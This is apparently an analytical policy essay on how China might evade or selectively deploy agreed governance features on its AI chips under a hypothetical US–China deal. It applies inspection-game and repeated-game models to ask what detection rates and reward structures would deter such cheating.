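# China's Incentives to Evade or Selectively Deploy Agreed Features on Its AI Chips

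## What a chip deal would ask of China, and three ways to cheat on it

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese one. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and China has responded by building up its own industry. One alternative to this contest is a deal in which China would put governance features into the chips it makes and get something in return. These features would let an outside party check or limit a chip's location, identity or use. No such deal exists as of December 2026. If one came about, Beijing might be tempted to take the benefits while keeping some chips outside the rules, and the strength of that temptation would depend a lot on the form of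 the benefits.

### From design to data centre

A chip begins as a design, a set of files that describe billions of transistors. A fab, or chip factory, prints the design layer by layer on a silicon wafer, and each wafer yields dozens of large AI processors. A different kind of factory makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a common base. Server makers mount the finished packages on boards with networking and cooling, and data centre operators wire thousands of them together. A secret AI programme would need every one of these steps, because a processor without HBM is of little use for large models and a few unconnected chips cannot train one.

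In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips and also builds the servers and clusters that use them. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) describes its newest cluster, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, and its plans for two more Ascend series in 2028 and 2029, and puts Huawei ahead of other Chinese chip developers. The others include Cambricon, Hygon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which is partly state-owned, runs China's most important advanced fabs. ChangXin Memory Technologies is the main Chinese firm working on HBM, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics are large packaging houses, and Inspur is a major server maker. The customers are cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the state telecoms operators, and many local governments.

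Only estimates exist of how many chips China's industry produces. It does not yet meet the country's needs, and analysts told ABC News that Chinese firms still often train their models on American chips. China would therefore enter a deal with a mixed stock of domestic chips and several generations of Nvidia chips. Rules for new Chinese chips would not cover the existing stock unless negotiators dealt with it separately.

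### Four features, at different stages of readiness

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the server sends the chip a challenge and the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most 100,000 × *t* kilometres away, or 1,000 kilometres for a ten-millisecond trip. Using several servers narrows the region, though congestion and roundabout routes make the estimate less precise. In many cases the method can tell which country a chip is in, but it can't identify the building.

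Nvidia already has a product close to this, called Fleet Intelligence, which is monitoring software that runs on the servers of companies that own its chips. Nvidia first presented it as an opt-in service for keeping machines healthy. On 30 November 2026 it changed the terms for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI computing power. Nvidia will require them to use the tool so that it can verify the location and identity of its chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It judges location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*, adds that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the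 tool is neither a GPS unit inside the chip nor a remote off switch.

American industry had been arguing about whether this was possible. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips through inspections, company declarations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for chips whose owners cooperate. Checking chips held by an uncooperative state would be much harder, and nobody has tested it.

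Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, is further along, because customers wanted it for ordinary security. As Nvidia describes its Fleet Intelligence service, software collects measurements from the chip while it runs, and the chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares them with the values expected from untampered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence offers this only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not attest it. Intel sells an attestation service that also handles Nvidia chips, but it forwards the chip's evidence to Nvidia for the check. With either service, the user has to trust the manufacturer. For an Ascend chip the manufacturer would be Huawei, and a foreign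 government would be very unlikely to accept Huawei's assurance about its own chip.

Usage metering would record how much computing a chip has done. In O'Gara and colleagues' design, a meter in a protected part of the processor counts clock cycles or something similar and signs the total. A verifier who already has the matching public key can then confirm that the total came from that device. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute would need such totals. Fleet Intelligence already streams data on utilisation and power, but for the owner's convenience. A meter that could resist tampering by a government exists only as a design. Even a perfect meter would count only the chips that report, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively if the regulator does not know which devices make up a cluster.

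Renewable licensing goes further than the other functions because it can stop a chip from working. The chip would run only with a cryptographic key from an authority, and the owner would have to request a new key after a set amount of computation. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the idea for high-risk uses or untrusted owners. So far it is only a proposal. It is attractive for a deal because the authority could respond to a violation by refusing to renew keys, without first finding the chips. However, it cannot restrict a chip that left the factory without it.

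Not all of these functions have to be built into the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which is chip features. Two more use outside devices, namely taps on the network between chips and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. For Chinese-made chips, the outside devices look more promising than on-chip features because both parties could vet them and fit them to existing hardware, whereas Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of on-chip features. They also expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain.

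### What each side would bring

A conditional deal would permit China to produce AI chips, and pay for that production, as long as agreed features and declarations are in place. China would probably have to fit the features to its chips and declare where it makes the chips, how many it makes and where they go. The declarations matter as much as the features, because a feature can provide information only about the chip that carries it.

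The other side has four main things to offer: HBM, chipmaking equipment, finished AI chips, and market access, such as an end to American pressure on third countries not to buy from Huawei. Beijing probably values these differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that he saw "a paucity of orders" while Chinese firms built up their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing is already passing up the H200, offering more chips like it would give China little reason to comply. HBM and chipmaking equipment might give it more reason, because they would relieve shortages in Chinese production, but they would also help China make chips that nobody governs.

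Both groups of researchers see room for this kind of trade. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators who can monitor what chips do have less need to keep them out of a country, though they add that rolling back export controls might require extremely high confidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified use could replace sweeping national bans and leave chip companies with more revenue. But both groups mostly have in mind American chips going abroad, where an American firm designs the hardware, holds the keys and can refuse the next shipment. None of that is true of an Ascend chip that SMIC makes for a customer in Shenzhen. The argument may carry over, but because the chip would give the outside party no leverage, all of its leverage would have to come from the benefits of the deal.

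Fleet Intelligence is a small example of how a reward could encourage the adoption of a feature. New American rules require licences for advanced chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would readily adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval. A state with a strategic programme has more to consider than a reseller with nothing to hide and an order to fill.

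A simple ban, by contrast, offers nothing in return for compliance and creates no declared channel that anyone could inspect, so every chip that violates it is equally hidden.

### Three routes, and what each would leave behind

Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm two things: that declared uses of AI computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They focus on thousands of chips running for months, so one missing crate of chips would not be a serious problem. Applying the same division one stage earlier, to chip production, gives three ways China could keep chips outside a deal.

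**A declared fab could make chips with the agreed features on one line and chips without them on another, or on the same line at night.** Inspectors would know the building and may have the right to enter it. The main evidence of cheating would be more wafers going in than the declared chips account for, or orders for HBM and packaging too large for the declared output. But fabs scrap a fair share of what they make and closely guard their yield figures, so a plant could blame a modest gap on poor yields. China could therefore divert, without much risk, roughly as many chips as fit within the gap that inspectors would have to tolerate.

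**Hidden fab capacity.** A secret fab has no declared building or production records to check, so detecting it depends on outside evidence: construction, use of electricity, water and chemicals, purchases of specialised machines, and engineers who have moved to a site that officially makes something else. If the fab is found, China would struggle to explain it, because failing to declare it is itself a violation. A diverted production line, by contrast, is easy to visit, but the diversion is hard to prove. Hiding a fab is also the expensive route, since an advanced fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and bring up to speed, and its chips would still need memory and packaging from somewhere.

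**Features absent or inactive on some chips.** China could deploy the features selectively, declaring its chips honestly but fitting or activating the features only where it expects checks, such as on exports and in data centres open to inspection. Inspectors can test whether a chip gives a valid attestation. They would have a good chance of finding the pattern if they could draw a random sample from the whole declared stock, but almost none if the host chose which chips they saw. A chip's failure to respond proves little on its own, because the chip may be broken, in storage or cut off from the network. O'Gara and colleagues note that the failure rate in large clusters is not negligible.

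China could combine these routes. It might put chips from a hidden fab in a declared data centre, where they would count as chips without the agreed features, or in a secret one, where finding them would again depend on power lines and satellite images.

An inspector who found ungoverned chips would still have to work out who decided to break the agreement. Beijing could order a secret programme, a company could skip a feature because it slows the chip, or a provincial official could ignore violations to protect a local data centre. If Beijing did not order the violation, it can be asked to punish it, and its reaction is informative. State and private decisions are hard to tell apart in China. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) lists local-government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities among the bodies whose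 projects rely on restricted Nvidia chips. Those purchases broke American rules rather than a Chinese commitment, so they are weak evidence of how the same bodies would treat an obligation that Beijing had accepted.

Not every ungoverned chip would violate the deal. Neither government is likely to let the other monitor its military computing, so a deal would probably exempt some chips openly, and China could lawfully keep those chips unmonitored. But without a limit on the number of exempt chips, China could use them for a covert project and would hardly need the three routes above.

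### Where diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but none of their agreements on AI covered chips. The May meeting in Beijing produced no signed text on AI, and by September the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Washington summit that followed set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but produced no major breakthrough (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

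On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An incident channel lets the two sides raise a suspected violation but doesn't give them anything to inspect.

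### Beijing's objection to foreign controls on chips

China has said fairly clearly what it dislikes about features of this kind. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips and to American experts' claims that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of the "backdoor" risks and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would allow remote control (Fortune, 2025).

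Beijing's complaints have since widened from the chip to the US law behind it. In July 2026 it denounced a move to add three chip-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rules, the foreign ministry spoke of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for American law reaching into other countries (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). In a statement, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for a return to consultation (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

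It is hard to know how much of this is fear and how much is industrial policy, since a security scare about Nvidia also helps Huawei sell chips. But the functions the regulator named in 2025, location tracking and remote shutdown, resemble the location reporting and expiring licences that a deal might require. Putting the features on Chinese-made chips would meet part of the objection, because Chinese engineers would design them and China could insist on a share in the keys. Part of the objection would remain if a foreign authority could still see where the chips are or let their licences lapse. A government that believes its own warnings would then have a reason to leave the features off its most sensitive machines, even if it did not want to build more computing power than the deal allowed, and outsiders could not distinguish that precaution from cheating.

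## Game theory: when cheating pays

If Beijing left the agreed features off some of its chips, whether out of caution or ambition, it would be risking the benefits of the deal for something it valued more. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how likely discovery must be for that risk to no longer be worth taking.

### What Beijing could gain and lose

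Ungoverned chips would let China hide military and intelligence computing from other countries. China could also use them to train larger models than the deal allowed, and perhaps overtake the United States in AI. No foreign authority could switch the chips off, and they would give China a reserve if Washington broke its word and cut off supplies.

Some people who design such systems share the fear of an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce internationally agreed rules. They consider letting each bloc build the safeguards for the other bloc's chips. They think this would probably fail for the processor itself, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

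Negotiators could reduce several of these gains even without detecting any cheating. Openly exempting a limited number of military chips would make secrecy less of a reason to cheat, and sharing control of the keys would make the off-switch less of a reason. The gain from a lead in AI would be harder to reduce, since neither side can offer the other a substitute.

If inspectors caught China cheating, it would lose whatever benefits the deal gave it. It might also face new sanctions and find later agreements harder to get. The United States would probably drop any limits it had accepted on its own AI programme. If China violated a simple ban instead, it would face only the penalties, because it would have no benefits from a deal to lose.

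### The one-shot condition

Suppose Beijing decides once, and count the value of honest compliance as zero. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains *g*, after paying for the secret project. If inspectors catch it, it ends up worse off than an honest China by *L*. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

Compliance is the better choice when this comes to zero or less, which means when

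*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 from undetected cheating and a loss of 30 if caught, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 10/40, or 25%. Its expected value is 8 − 6 = 2 at a 20% chance of detection and 7 − 9 = −2 at 30%. If half of that loss of 30 consisted of withdrawn benefits, a ban with the same penalties but no benefits to withdraw would reduce *L* to 15 and raise the threshold to 40%.

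A small gain therefore calls for only modest monitoring. Decisive superiority in AI, meaning a lead that rivals could not recover from, would be a much larger gain:

| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed if the loss is 30 | Loss needed if detection is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30 |
| 100 | 77% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3,000 |

If China would gain 1,000 from cheating, the other side must either catch nearly every attempt or threaten a loss a hundred times greater than before to deter it. Cutting off memory chips, in any quantity, probably wouldn't hurt China that much.

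Inspectors also have to find the violation in time. If they discover a covert project after it has trained its model, China keeps part of what it gained, and *L* shrinks. If what it keeps is worth more than the punishment, China is better off cheating even if it is certain to be caught. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) concludes that an AI agreement must prevent violations as well as deter them, and favours chips that block forbidden computations. That would not stop China from running them on chips from a hidden production line. Aarne and Petrie add that a state that got around the enforcement would gain more than one that cheated on an agreement with only monitoring, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

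### What recent models of AI agreements add

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has the model closest to this problem. Two countries agree to pause frontier AI development, and each can secretly carry on. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances and the other fails to respond. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so the chance of detection needed to deter it is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan derives this figure less directly, from a model in which findings arrive at random and count only if they come within a response window, the time a country has to act before the cheater catches up. With a 12-month window, monitors would need to produce a finding about once every 31 months on average.

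With a 32% chance of detection, an attempt to cheat would still have a 68% chance of success. The agreement holds only because cheating is not worth trying, and a government unsure of its rival's payoffs would want a higher chance of detection. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. On Gan's figures, the most that either would spend at the start would buy about a 49% chance of catching a secret advance in time.

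That margin shrinks as the agreement ages. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years in. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. A conditional chip deal could have the same problem, since it would let China keep making chips and might even supply memory for them.

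Deterrence in Gan also requires the injured country to be willing to respond. If a renewed race is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to tolerate it, in which case detection does not deter cheating. In a variant where a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart the race is not credible for the first six months.

How much a state wants to win matters even more in Aarne and Petrie's model. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1, and of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let *V* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins. The agreement is stable when

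*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

With *V* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could plausibly keep the chance below that. Once *V* passes about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even if it brings no head start and the cheater has only an even chance of winning. They say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put *V* between 2 and 10. Their encouraging result therefore depends on assuming that states care mostly about keeping what they have. It also depends on treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which they acknowledge makes racing look less attractive than it probably is.

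*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state that is ahead, level or behind would choose to pause the development of superintelligence. The model leaves out secrecy and inspection, and sets the risk of losing control of the technology by racing at 15%. If the winner takes everything and the outcome depends closely on who is ahead, a state level with its rival will join the rival in pausing only if it thinks loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state far behind, the threshold is about 4.2. Under the same conditions, a leader far ahead has almost nothing to gain by racing against a rival that pauses. China has less computing power than the United States, so it would resemble the state that is behind and be more tempted to use its rival's restraint to catch up.

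Under the same formula, the threshold for evenly matched states would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the loser received 30% of the value of winning. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the need for inspection, if the loser trusted the winner to share.

### The inspection game

These models mostly take the chance of detection as given or fix it by agreement. In practice, inspectors choose where to look, and those being inspected try to guess where. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the method later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

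Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, posed the basic problem in 1962, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if none occurs, and the other side's score is the reverse. A fixed plan is useless because the other side would cheat in the period without an inspection. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

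The other side's best reply is to cheat in the first period with a probability of one third. If it waits, it sees whether the inspector has used up the inspection. If so, it can cheat safely in the second period and does. Otherwise, it complies. When both play this way, the inspector catches a violation in one case out of nine and misses a violation in four. In the other four, nobody cheats.

The same logic applies when the inspector can visit at any time but has to pay for each visit. Inspectors can't settle on always visiting, because nobody would cheat and their government would want to stop paying for visits, or on never visiting, because cheating would then be safe. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. Suppose a visit always uncovers a violation. The inspector then visits just often enough that cheating gains nothing on average, which is again *g*/(*g* + *L*),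 or 25% in the example above. The other side cheats just often enough that the average saving from a visit equals its cost. If a visit costs 1 and catching a violation saves 20, it cheats 5% of the time.

This has an odd consequence known as the "paradox of penalties" (*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026). If the loss rises from 30 to 90, the inspector needs to visit only 10% of the time, but cheating stays at 5% because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. In theory, harsher sanctions would save money on inspections without reducing violations, while halving the cost of a visit would halve violations. The same paper reports that laboratory experiments do find less inspection when punishment is harsher, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

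The inspector can deter cheating if it can announce a policy and be held to it. Michael Maschler introduced this idea, called inspector leadership, in the 1960s. The inspector announces the probability of a visit but keeps the dates secret. If that probability is slightly above 25%, the other side loses on average by cheating and so has no reason to do it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds that the inspector can even commit to the same random schedule as before, and the other side will comply for as long as inspections remain.

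This is an argument for writing the frequency of inspections into a chip deal and setting aside the money in advance. Otherwise, every year without a violation would make the next inspection look like a waste. The inspecting government might also skip an inspection to avoid spoiling a summit.

Random tests of chips work in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. If China slipped 1,000 doctored chips into the declared supply, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With about 290 doctored chips, the chance would be 25%.

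False alarms weaken all of these results. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes them in its inspection model. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party with probability *f*, that party loses *f* × *L* on average. The chance of detection then has to reach (*g* + *f* × *L*)/(*g* + *L*). With false alarms in 5% of cases, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to about 29%. Broken chips and poor yields would cause many honest discrepancies under a chip deal, so treating each one as a violation would make compliance less attractive.

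### Monitoring that reveals too much

More inspection would solve most of these difficulties if opening up to inspectors did a state no military harm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that can arm in secret and a rival that can bargain with it, watch it, or respond by arming or attacking. Under that condition, some deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could open up until it had almost no chance of hiding anything.

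Monitoring usually does some harm to the side being monitored, since inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating but not reveal so much that the monitoring side gains more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman express this as a minimum and a maximum level of openness, and if the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work. A bigger gain from cheating raises the minimum. If AI superiority were valuable enough to require 97% detection, inspectors might need to go almost anywhere at short notice, which few governments would tolerate.

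Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq's example also shows that refusing inspections does not always prove a violation. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which their intelligence services could monitor without inspections. Case studies like these show that the problem is real and has sometimes been decisive, but they do not show how often it will be.

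In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined which technologies make the problem worst. They compare technologies by distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, meaning how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Missile silos are fairly easy to recognise and serve one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this framework to AI and places AI data centres between missiles and biotechnology, because they are large and consume a lot of power but may serve businesses, spies and soldiers with the same machines.

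Fabs probably belong nearer to the biotechnology end. Vaynman and Volpe studied whole weapons and left out components and factories, so applying their theory to fabs goes beyond what they tested. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors as well as its Ascend AI chips, and it can make both on the same advanced lines from the same blank wafers. The main difference is in the masks, the patterned plates that carry the design, so counting the wafers that enter the building would not reveal how many became AI chips.

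An inspector could tell whether a plant was making AI processors or phone processors by checking the masks or the finished wafers, since AI processors are several times larger. But the same visit might expose Huawei's designs, SMIC's yields and the foreign machines the plant depends on. American officials could use knowledge of those machines to choose their next export control. Beijing would therefore have good reason to refuse inspections even if it did not intend to cheat, and a stronger reason if the production line also made chips for its armed forces.

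The conflict is probably milder at the packaging plant. AI processors, unlike phone processors, need HBM, so an inspector could count the packages that contain it without learning how the fab works. The count would still miss any AI processors the fab sent to an undeclared packaging plant.

Researchers disagree about how far technology can ease the conflict. Daley worries that better analysis will make it worse. Even records that show only whether a data centre complied might reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power if they were combined with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected state would then hand over less, and its rival would have more doubt about its compliance and demand more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can check what leaves the building, but considers it still conjecture whether this would hold up against a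 hostile state.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they expect that about five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. This would use special-purpose hardware and a jointly checked facility that keeps each side's data private. Their hope is reasonable for computing, because cryptography can prove some facts about a calculation without revealing the rest, but a fab has no established equivalent for proving how many wafers of each design it has processed.

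Technical progress would not settle how much certainty is enough. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

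### How much enforcement does a treaty need?

Some legal scholars have questioned whether deliberate cheating is the main danger. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or the time it takes to change an economy, and the best response is to clarify, assist and persuade. They thought sanctions were costly and seldom worked. A chip deal would certainly produce such violations. For example, a software update might break attestation on thousands of machines, or a province might not know exactly what its data centres had bought.

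George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that good compliance records prove little, because states tend to sign treaties that require only slightly more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required states to change their behavior a lot. Deeper agreements offer larger gains from cheating and so need stronger enforcement. China would probably comply with an agreement to put location checks on a small number of exported Ascend chips, but the deal would change very little. It would have much more to gain from evading a limit on its total chip production or on the computing power of its largest projects.

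The two accounts fit different violations. The managerial approach of Chayes and Chayes seems right for violations caused by broken software or confused local officials, where heavy penalties would only make honest mistakes more damaging. The approach offers little protection against a covert project ordered by Beijing, which would already understand the rule and have the means to obey it. Negotiators would have to decide in advance which discrepancies would lead to talks and which would put the deal's benefits at risk.

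Strong enforcement can also make a deal harder to reach, as James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States that care about the future have more to lose from a broken agreement, so they are more likely to keep it. But they also expect to live with its terms for longer, which gives them a reason to hold out for better ones. Beijing might bargain harder over HBM deliveries or the number of inspections if it expected the terms to bind for ten years. Repeated dealings also let the other side reward compliance in stages, which considerably changes the incentive to cheat.

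### Assumed payoffs and a single China

None of the payoffs in these models comes from evidence about what Beijing wants. The 10 and the 30 above are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values that model places on survival and control. The formulas can show the direction of an effect. For example, a larger gain from cheating calls for more detection, and faster detection makes a head start less useful. But they can't predict whether China would cheat under a particular deal. Beijing would also act on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which might be far from the true chance and which the other side could not observe.

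The models also treat China as a single actor with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues list this among their simplifications and note that many smaller contests go on inside every country. In China, each ministry, province and company would have its own gains and losses. If a company would gain 10 by leaving a feature off its chips and expected at worst a fine worth 5 from Beijing, deterring it would take a 67% chance of detection, even if the state as a whole stood to lose 30 and would comply at 25%. China's pollution record includes examples of firms in that position. Foreign threats to withdraw memory or equipment would not affect such a company unless Beijing passed the loss on to it.

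## Theory of inducements: how the form and timing of rewards change the incentive

A reward that arrives every year gives Beijing something to lose every year. Once a reward has been delivered in full, threatening to withdraw it no longer deters cheating, however generous the reward was. The one-shot condition does not capture this difference because it treats everything China would lose by being caught as a single number. Splitting that loss by year makes it possible to compare forms of reward, some of which help a country that cheats.

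### The repeated condition

Suppose the deal gives China benefits worth *b* each year, and secretly running ungoverned chips adds *c* in each year China cheats. Inspectors catch the cheating with probability *h* each year. If caught, China keeps that year's gains but gets nothing afterwards. China values a benefit due next year at *d* times the same benefit today, where *d* lies between 0 and 1.

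An honest China receives *b* now, *d* × *b* for next year, *d*² × *b* for the year after, and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *d*). If it cheats for a year, it gains *c* at once and runs a risk *h* of losing everything from next year on. Those future benefits are worth *d* × *b*/(1 − *d*) today. Compliance is therefore the better choice when *c* is no larger than *h* × *d* × *b*/(1 − *d*), or

*c*/*b* ≤ *dh*/(1 − *d*).

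Cheating every year until caught leads to the same limit.

If China has a 20% chance of being caught each year and *d* is 0.9, the future benefits are worth nine times this year's, and the expected loss from cheating is 1.8 times *b*. China would therefore comply as long as a year of cheating were worth less than 1.8 times the yearly reward. If *d* is 0.5, the future benefits are worth only as much as this year's, and the limit drops to 0.2 times *b*. Better inspection can't fully make up for the lower *d*, because even certain detection would raise the limit only to *b*.

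*d* depends partly on Beijing's patience, but it also falls if Beijing thinks that the deal may collapse or that benefits will matter less later than they do now. Expecting rapid AI progress would lead it to think both. If China's leaders thought AI would settle the balance of power within three years, memory chips due in the fifth year would be worth little to them, which would lower *d*, and an extra year of secret training now would be worth a lot, which would raise *c*.

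Some people expect progress that fast. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, until 2040. His group, the AI Futures Project, released it in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. A Chinese government that shared that estimate would be harder to hold to a long deal than one that saw AI as an ordinary industry. But if the deal itself slowed AI down on both sides, later rewards would matter again and *d* would recover.

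Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a little over 6% a year. If a government's patience alone would put *d* at 0.95, this risk would lower it to about 0.89. At the same 20% chance of detection, the limit would then fall from 3.8 to 1.6.

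The formula overstates how well inspections deter cheating because it assumes that China gets nothing after it is caught. A hidden fab could go on making chips. If China keeps *c* after losing *b*, the limit becomes *dh*/(1 − *d* + *dh*), which is 0.64 when *d* is 0.9 and 0.17 when *d* is 0.5. Because this limit is always below 1, no amount of inspection would deter cheating that was worth more each year than the reward, unless the deal also provided for closing the fab.

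### The same problem in wages

Labour economists have studied a similar condition for decades. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, started from the fact that employers cannot observe effort without cost. Employers therefore pay more than workers could get elsewhere and dismiss anyone they catch shirking. Schlicht (1985), in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device*, wrote that dismissal must "bite", meaning that the worker has to be worse off without the job.

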